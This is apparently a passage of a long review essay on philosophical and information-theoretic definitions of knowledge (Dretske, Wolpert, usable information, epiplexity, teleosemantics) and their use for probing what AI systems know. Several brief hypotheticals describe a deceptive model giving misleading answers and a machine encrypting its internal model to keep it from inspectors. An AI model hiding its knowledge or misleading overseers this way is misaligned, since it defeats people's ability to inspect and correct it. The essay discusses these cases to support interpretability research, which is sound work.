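But the 2017 entry also describes philosophers who work differently. Edward Craig (1990) asked what people use the concept of knowledge for, and answered that it helps them pick out reliable informants. He defended an account that fits this purpose even though it has intuitive counterexamples. Hilary Kornblith (2002) treats knowledge as a natural kind that can be studied scientifically. Researchers use intuition to identify clear cases and then investigate what those cases have in common, so some intuitions may turn out to be wrong. Flint's method is similar. He starts from a genome or a computer with a camera and looks for a shared physical property. So not all of these philosophers are fixated on words, even according to Flint's main source.

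Flint's complaint about subjects is more justified. Craig's account needs informants and people who want information from them, and Kornblith's includes animals, which are still subjects.

Timothy Williamson (2000) thinks trying to analyse knowledge was a mistake, because knowledge is more basic than the notions philosophers have used to define it. He equates a person's evidence with what they know, and describes knowledge as the most general factive mental state, where "factive" means that you can be in the state only if its content is true. His account therefore also requires a mind. He argues only against defining knowledge in terms of other epistemic notions, which doesn't show that a physical definition is impossible, but his account doesn't give Flint anything to measure.

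### Dretske's account of information

Dretske did consider an alternative to starting with subjects. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, he writes that if you begin with fully developed cognitive systems, you assume what you wanted to explain. On his view, information existed before minds and was the raw material for them.

He built on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which is also where mutual information comes from. Mutual information is an average over many signals, and it gives a number of bits without specifying what they are about. Dretske wanted the content of a single signal. He defined a signal r as carrying the information that s is F if and only if

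P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the two together. Information could also disappear through copying. If C makes B 0.91 likely and B makes A 0.91 likely, C may make A only about 0.83 likely.

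Dretske then defines knowledge as belief produced by information. A mirage doesn't carry the information that there is water, because it can appear when there is none. Henry's view of the barn doesn't carry the information that it is a barn either, if the fakes count as real possibilities.

Critics have challenged that proviso. In *Probability and information* (1983), Patrick Suppes objected that some error remains in any observation, however carefully people try to remove it. Dretske's reply to such objections involves the idea that only relevant alternatives count, but someone has to decide which are relevant. Flint had the same difficulty with mutual information when he didn't specify what should vary between runs. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that Dretske's theory is inadequate and that nobody can tighten it without bringing back some theory of justification.

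The k in the definition also seems to bring back a subject, and Jaeger (2004) describes Dretske's information as relative to a subject's background knowledge. If you learn that a chess knight is not on a particular square, you can work out where it is only if you have already ruled out all but one of the other squares. Dretske answers that you can eliminate k by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver knew before. This may remove the need for a mind, but you still have to decide what counts as the receiver and where it ends.

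Dretske's more useful idea for Flint is about how a system codes information. In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from the same book, Dretske (1981) imagines a car with 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph. The speedometer distinguishes all of them, so it carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A connected device plays one of four tones to signal which gear a learner should use. At 43 mph it plays the third tone, which covers speeds from 25 to 49 and so carries 2 bits. Averaged over all speeds, the tones have only about 1.7 bits of mutual information with the speed.

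Dretske holds that this loss makes classification possible, because a system that preserves every difference has not yet treated any two things as the same. He associates sensation with detailed coding, which he calls analog, and concepts with selective coding, which he calls digital. A child with sharp eyes may take in more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil, because the child has not yet recoded what she sees into digital form.

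This is a good answer to the recorder counterexample that refuted Flint's third definition. The recorder hasn't classified anything, no matter how many images it stores, and neither has the video camera drifting through space.

Discarding information can't be the whole answer, because it is easy to do. Even a fuse does it, by sorting all possible currents into those that blow it and those that don't. Dretske says his gear-change device also lacks something, because it cannot learn to respond to different ranges. He defines belief in terms of internal structures that have acquired, through learning, the function of carrying certain information. What counts as knowledge then depends partly on a structure's history, an idea also central to teleosemantics.

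Flint could have found this work through the 2017 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which cites Dretske's book and quotes him twice on knowledge in animals, although it doesn't explain his theory of information. The January 2026 revision would have helped Flint even less with his question. Ichikawa cut the discussion of animals to a sentence and left the passages on Craig, Kornblith and Williamson almost unchanged. He added more history, including similar cases from the twelfth-century philosopher Śrīharṣa and from Bertrand Russell, whose example is a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. He also added Duncan Pritchard's proposal to replace luck with risk.

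Dretske's theory barely covers action, which Flint thought essential. Piccinini and Hetherington combine the two by arguing that knowing that p is a kind of know-how: knowing how to represent the fact that p, ground the representation in that fact, and use it to guide action when needed. Because this know-how is an ability, the crew of Flint's sinking ship could know the coastline without ever using their chart. But the account is about agents and their nervous systems, so it doesn't settle whether the paper chart itself contains knowledge.

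### Do the definitions help with AI systems?

Flint also says he did not find this literature helpful for determining whether machine-learned systems understand more than people expected. Researchers have since tried to apply it to language models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a model could meet, and tried some of them on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the claim that platypuses are mammals.

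The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore failed a strict definition of knowledge as true belief, which requires accepting everything that follows from a belief and nothing that contradicts it. It met the definition of knowledge as justified true belief because it could explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. It also met a practical definition, which requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions about relevant matters.

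The strict definition is too demanding, since nobody believes every logical consequence of what they believe. The other results show that whether a model "knows" something can depend on the definition, and experts disagree about that. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

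These tests don't meet Flint's need, because they mostly rely on a model's answers. A deceptive model could give misleading answers, and a vacuum cleaner might not answer at all. One definition requires a belief to come from aiming at the truth. For that definition, Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model to see whether it distinguishes reliable from unreliable training data, but they say how to test for this is still an open question.

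Sensitivity, which is not among their five definitions, may be more useful. They credit JTB to Nozick, although his own condition was sensitivity. You can often only imagine what a person would have believed if the facts had been different, but you can change a network's input and run it again. Kripke's example is then a practical warning that if all the real barns in your test are red and all the fakes are green, a network that only detects red will appear to recognise barns.

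### Solving for Karl's beliefs

Philosophers of mind had asked something much closer to Flint's question decades earlier. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a 1974 paper by David Lewis about an imaginary man called Karl. You know everything about Karl as a physical system, and you have to work out from those facts what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, but allowed only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version lets you look inside Karl, as Flint wanted to do with the vacuum cleaner.

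Lewis didn't think anyone could carry this out on a real person. Chalmers thinks it is more realistic for an AI system, because researchers can inspect almost everything it computes. He proposes a "thought logger" that would list a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. Finding individual concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them, and whether it represents this as a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

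According to Chalmers, theories of what internal states represent mostly rely on two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the second is that it represents whatever it helps the system deal with in later processing and behaviour. Flint's definitions based on mutual information resemble the first principle, and his kidnap test resembles the second. Chalmers reports that philosophers widely believe neither principle is enough alone and increasingly combine the two. Flint found counterexamples to each separately, but his review doesn't consider combining them.

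An experiment with the board game Othello shows how a combination can work. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the game, then trained probes (simple classifiers) to read the state of each square from the network's activations. This showed that the network had information about the board. When they changed the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece, which showed that it used the information. Flint's metal case would fail the second part of this test, because changing the traces in it would not change what the computer did.

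Chalmers describes limits to the method. The researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and each probe covers one proposition chosen in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) went a little further by training separate probes for names and countries, and another for which ones belong together, so that they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This also worked in a small artificial setting. Another approach, sparse autoencoders, can find millions of features without a prepared list, but these are mostly concepts, and a thought logger would need whole propositions. Models' written reasoning consists of propositions, but it often misrepresents how they reached their answers. Chalmers expects the full project to take decades.

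So Flint's verdict is fair to the search for a fourth condition, but too harsh on philosophy more widely. He also hoped to learn how to build goal-directed systems without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and even Lewis and Chalmers offer little help with that. Chalmers doesn't assume a mind, and allows that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. But he still starts with a thermostat, as Lewis starts with Karl, whereas Flint wanted to start with a region of space that might not contain a knower.

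## Do accounts the review left out answer its question?

Flint suspected that his review had missed a lot of relevant work and asked readers to suggest more, but the review got no comments on the Alignment Forum. In a follow-up essay he considered four explanations of how the artifact differs from the rock and the drifting camera. He imagined that the artifact's makers wanted any intelligent species to be able to read it. It begins with pictures that explain how to read a more finely printed section, and each section explains the next, up to a theory of spaceship design. A clever enough mind could work out the same theory from the camera's recordings.

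A chemistry textbook can't predict anything by itself, but Flint doubts that anyone would say it contains no knowledge. This is a problem for the view that knowledge requires a capacity for prediction as well as a match with the territory. Flint also objects to defining knowledge as a map together with a decoder that uses it to make predictions. A superintelligence might be able to derive chemistry from an ordinary rock, he argues, and the rock would then contain as much knowledge as the textbook.

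Knowledge might be relative to a recipient, so that the artifact contains knowledge for us and the camera doesn't. Flint thinks people probably could decode the recordings if they had enough time. He also asks whether making knowledge relative to a recipient would mean there is no objective difference between a careful history of a battle and a book of careless stories about it. You might also define knowledge as whatever lets us achieve our goals despite obstacles. Flint agrees, but says this only restates his question, which is what gives us that ability.

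His reply about recipients is the weakest of the four. A quantity can depend on a reader and still be objective, just as a car's speed is objective even though it depends on what you measure it against. Anyone who knows the language will learn more about the battle from the careful history. And if people need far more time to learn the theory from the recordings than from the artifact, the extra time may be the difference Flint was looking for.

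### Wolpert's inference devices

Flint later reviewed a theory by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute and found it elegant because it doesn't assume a boundary around the agent. Wolpert argued in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that devices for observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure. He extended this into a definition of knowledge in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). The definition starts with a set of possible universes, each a complete history from beginning to end.

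An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, over these universes. X picks out the question under consideration in each universe, perhaps from the state of a forecaster's brain this morning. Y picks out the answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. A third function, Γ, gives the true value of something, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is some question x such that in every universe where X = x,

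Y = 1 if Γ = γ, and Y = −1 otherwise.

Wolpert's smallest example has three universes:

| Universe | X | Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Here X = 1 works as the question "Is Γ equal to 1?" The answer is yes in universe a and no in universe c, and both answers are correct. X = 2 works as the question "Is Γ equal to 2?" because X = 2 occurs only in universe b, where the answer is no.

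No device can infer everything. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own answer, Y, and ask whether that answer is no. A correct device would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, so Y would equal −Y, which is impossible when Y is 1 or −1. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how powerful the device is, so it rules out the intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which could predict the entire future.

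Two devices can't both infer each other's answers either, if any question to one can occur alongside any question to the other. Suppose you ask one device, Alice, whether Bob's answer is no, and the other, Bob, whether Alice's answer is yes. Alice is right only if their answers differ, and Bob is right only if they match, so they can't both be right.

Flint objects that X and Y can be any functions. Suppose a camera in his house keeps the last ten seconds of video. Let Γ be his sleepiness on a scale from 0 to 255, and let X be the brightness of the top-left pixel at noon, on the same scale. A brightness of 40 then counts as the question "Is his sleepiness 40?" Suppose someone outside the universe has a perfect model for estimating sleepiness from an image. Let Y be 1 if the model's estimate equals the brightness of the pixel, and −1 if it doesn't. The answers are always right, so the camera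 weakly infers how sleepy Flint is, although it only stores pictures and the understanding is in Y, which somebody else supplied.

Wolpert acknowledges that weak inference is very unrestrictive and that a device can get credit for being right by accident. His stricter notion of physical knowledge also requires the device, within some set of universes, to answer yes about the true value and no about the other values. Wolpert says a rock on the moon doesn't know whether it is in sunlight on this theory, because it can't answer questions.

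But Flint's trick works here too. Let X be the question "Are you in sunlight?" if the number of atoms in the rock is even, and "Are you in the dark?" if it is odd. Let Y be 1 if the rock is warm and the number is even, or if it is cold and the number is odd, and −1 otherwise. If the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight, and the number can be odd or even in either case, X and Y meet all of Wolpert's formal conditions, which don't require that anyone actually ask the question.

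Flint concluded that weak inference is probably necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. A loose definition suits Wolpert's impossibility proofs, because a condition that nothing can meet is still impossible to meet when made stricter. It doesn't suit the search for deceptive AI systems, where Flint worried mainly about false positives.

### Why computation matters

Flint concluded more broadly from these failures that a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on computation can't distinguish a machine that only records data from one that also builds a model from the data. The two machines differ only in the computation they do, and building the model usually loses information. Yet we often want to say that only the second machine has knowledge.

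Mutual information doesn't quite fit this description, because it can score the recorder higher than the model-builder. That is no better, since a definition has to allow computation to increase knowledge, as it did for the computer that multiplied 127 by 389.

Flint suggested measuring how complex Y has to be by its circuit complexity, which is roughly the number of elementary logical operations needed to compute it. If a vacuum cleaner has only raw video of its owner, Y has to include a model of what sleepy people look like. Once the vacuum cleaner has worked out and stored how sleepy its owner is, Y only has to look up that number and compare it with another. Knowledge would accumulate as the simplest possible Y became simpler.

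This was only a brief suggestion, and you could get around it by moving the model from Y into X. If X is the outside model's estimate of the owner's sleepiness, and Y is 1 whenever the camera is on, then X = 40 occurs only when the owner's sleepiness is 40. Yes is then always the right answer, and Y is about as simple as a function can be. Counting the complexity of X as well would prevent this, and so would Wolpert's requirement that the device answer no about the wrong values.

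### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already developed a measure of information that takes computation into account. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they don't help someone who can't decrypt them.

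Their measure depends on a class V of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. If M is a memory and T is what the reader wants to predict, the usable information is

I_V(M → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|M)

H_V(T|M) is the uncertainty a reader still has after seeing the memory and using the best method in V. It is measured as the lowest achievable average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the method gave to what happened. H_V(T) is the same quantity without the memory. If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals the mutual information.

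Suppose a vacuum cleaner's owner is equally likely to be sleepy or alert, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and readers can look at only one memory cell. If no single pixel of the stored video helps them predict the owner's state, they have 0 bits of usable information. The machine then runs a model that is right nine times out of ten, whether the owner is sleepy or alert, and stores the answer in one cell. Reading that cell leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so readers now have about 0.53 bits of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such processing makes existing information easier to use but doesn't create new information about the world.

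Xu and colleagues show that when prediction is limited to linear regression, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the quantity being predicted. The experiments that used regression to find belief states in transformers were therefore in effect measuring the information usable by linear regression.

Usable information gives good results for Flint's orbiting rock and the sunken ship's chart. Any realistic reader would learn almost nothing about human affairs from the rock. The chart is highly informative to readers who understand charts, even if nobody reads it before the ship sinks.

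One objection is that someone has to choose the readers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an observer-relative version of Shannon information. But you could calculate it for readers ranging from weak to strong and see how much ability they need before the information becomes usable. This would be close to Flint's idea of finding the simplest Y.

It still wouldn't reliably catch a deceptive machine, because a vacuum cleaner could encrypt its model of the owner and keep the key, leaving the information useful to the machine but useless to outside inspectors. What matters here is whether the part of the machine that chooses its actions can use the information, and you can't identify that part without already knowing something about how the machine works.

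The alien artifact raises a different problem. The principles of spaceship design are the same in every run of the system, so there is no uncertainty about them for the artifact to reduce. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned only from the rules of its games and its own play. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although it became better than any human player.

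Finzi and colleagues imagine describing data as briefly as possible with limited computing time, by writing down a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. They call the length of the model the data's "epiplexity". A file of random passwords has very little, because it has no pattern to learn. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict Conway's Game of Life from its short rule alone, but a limited observer does better by also learning which patterns appear and how they move. So a simple rule can produce data with a lot of structure to learn.

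Measuring epiplexity requires choosing a computing budget but not what to predict. However, epiplexity is the amount of structure an observer could learn from something, and the drifting camera's recordings might contain more learnable structure than the artifact does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to what an agent has already learned. But the paper's main definition is the mutual information between the agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment, which brings back the problem of the recorder.

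### Information that helps something survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look at what information does for the system that has it, so they don't have to choose a reader. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They measure the system's "viability" by how low the entropy of its possible states remains. A living bird stays within a narrow range of physical states, but after it dies it gradually decays into a much wider range.

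They test whether information matters by imagining that the connection between a system and its environment is scrambled. Rocks swapped between fields will be just as likely to survive the next year. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm seas and cool air will be about as strong an hour later. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will be more likely to die if you put them in random parts of the forest. This is similar to Flint's kidnap test, except that the system's goal is always survival, so nobody has to decide what it is trying to do.

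In their computer model, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. The agent can eat the food immediately if it is in any of the three middle places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes about 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits have no effect on its survival.

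This definition correctly gives almost no semantic information to the rock, and none to a recorder that would last just as long with the wrong footage on it. But it also gives none to the artifact, or to the chart on a ship that will sink whatever the crew know. A vacuum cleaner's model of its owner counts only if it helps the machine survive over the period studied. If you choose a period of one week, you will miss a system that is waiting until next month to use what it knows. Flint gave up the kidnap test partly because of cases like this.

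Researchers have since applied the idea to animals looking for food. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) measures viability by a simulated forager's expected lifetime. According to *The Physics of Life* (2025), adding noise to the forager's sensor doesn't affect its survival until the noise passes a threshold, after which survival steadily declines. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to include information that a system needs to achieve its goal. This would cover a vacuum cleaner that uses its knowledge for something other than survival, but someone would have to specify its goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

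Their definition also depends on where you draw the boundary between the system and its environment. They suggest trying different boundaries and timescales and choosing those that give the most semantic information, which might identify agents automatically. This is very close to Flint's hope of finding agents without assuming a boundary, but they left the search for future work.

### What a map was made to reflect

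Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, favours a theory of meaning called teleosemantics. In his version, a symbol means whatever some process of optimization has shaped it to reflect. The mutual information between a map and a coast is the same in both directions, but this theory explains why the map is about the coast and not the reverse, since the mapmaker changes the map to fit the coast.

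Philosophers usually apply this idea to living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories derive a representation's meaning from the functions of what creates it or responds to it. Their supporters generally take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. In a well-known example, a frog snaps at small black spots because the spots its ancestors saw were often flies, so the spot means "fly". Demski also allows other kinds of optimization, including the training of a language model.

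Teleosemantics does well on Flint's examples. The rock means nothing, because nothing shaped it to reflect human affairs. The ship's chart is about the coast even if nobody uses it, because the crew drew it to match the coast. A camera's images have meaning because engineers designed it to record light accurately, but they didn't design it to reflect people's moods. This is the distinction Flint wanted between a vacuum cleaner with stored video and one that understands psychology. But meaning isn't enough for knowledge, since an inaccurate chart is also about the coast. Knowledge would also require that the optimization had succeeded.

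The usual objection involves an imaginary man called Swampman, who forms by chance from matter in a swamp and is physically just like an ordinary person. He seems to have thoughts about the world, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped them. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers two responses.

You could insist that meaning depends on a real history of optimization. Swampman's thoughts would then mean nothing at first, though his brain would soon start adjusting them to fit his surroundings. Demski cites the philosopher David Papineau, who argues that a theory of meaning only has to cover things that actually happen. The claim that water is H₂O isn't wrong just because you can imagine another chemical that behaves like water.

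Or you could call something optimized if treating it as optimized helps you predict its features. Swampman's thoughts then have meaning from the start, but so do gas molecules in space that briefly happen to spell out "1+1=2". Demski sees a choice between accepting that result and denying that Swampman's thoughts have meaning at first. A commenter suggested requiring one mechanism that produces the symbol and another that uses it, such as a frog's eyes and tongue, whatever their history. This excludes the gas and includes Swampman, but the commenter acknowledged that it may be unclear which user a symbol is for.

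Flint's requirements don't rule out using history. He asked about accumulation, which takes time, and he allowed a test to involve re-running the whole system. If the crew draw their chart inside the closed system, an observer can examine their work. But a test that depends on history can't be applied to a single physical state, because it would treat two identical charts differently if one of them had formed by chance. By such a test, a chance duplicate of a deceptive AI system would have no knowledge at first, although it would be just as dangerous as the original. Flint asked for conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, so this counts against the definition. But such duplicates don't occur in practice, and he worried less about missed cases than about false positives.

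In a comment on Demski's original post about teleosemantics, Flint raised a different problem. To find out what the concept "thermodynamics" refers to, you may need to know about the people who shaped it and what they were trying to do. To understand their goals and concepts, you would have to study the minds that shaped those, and so on. Another reader replied that not all optimization needs a mind.

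Neither of Demski's posts mentions Flint's sequence on knowledge, but Flint's earlier work on optimization supports the reader's reply. Flint defines optimization without mentioning minds, as a system's tendency towards certain target states, so his definition could in principle stop the regress. To use it here, you would need to show that the target states are those in which the map matches the territory, but Flint had found no satisfactory way to define such a match.
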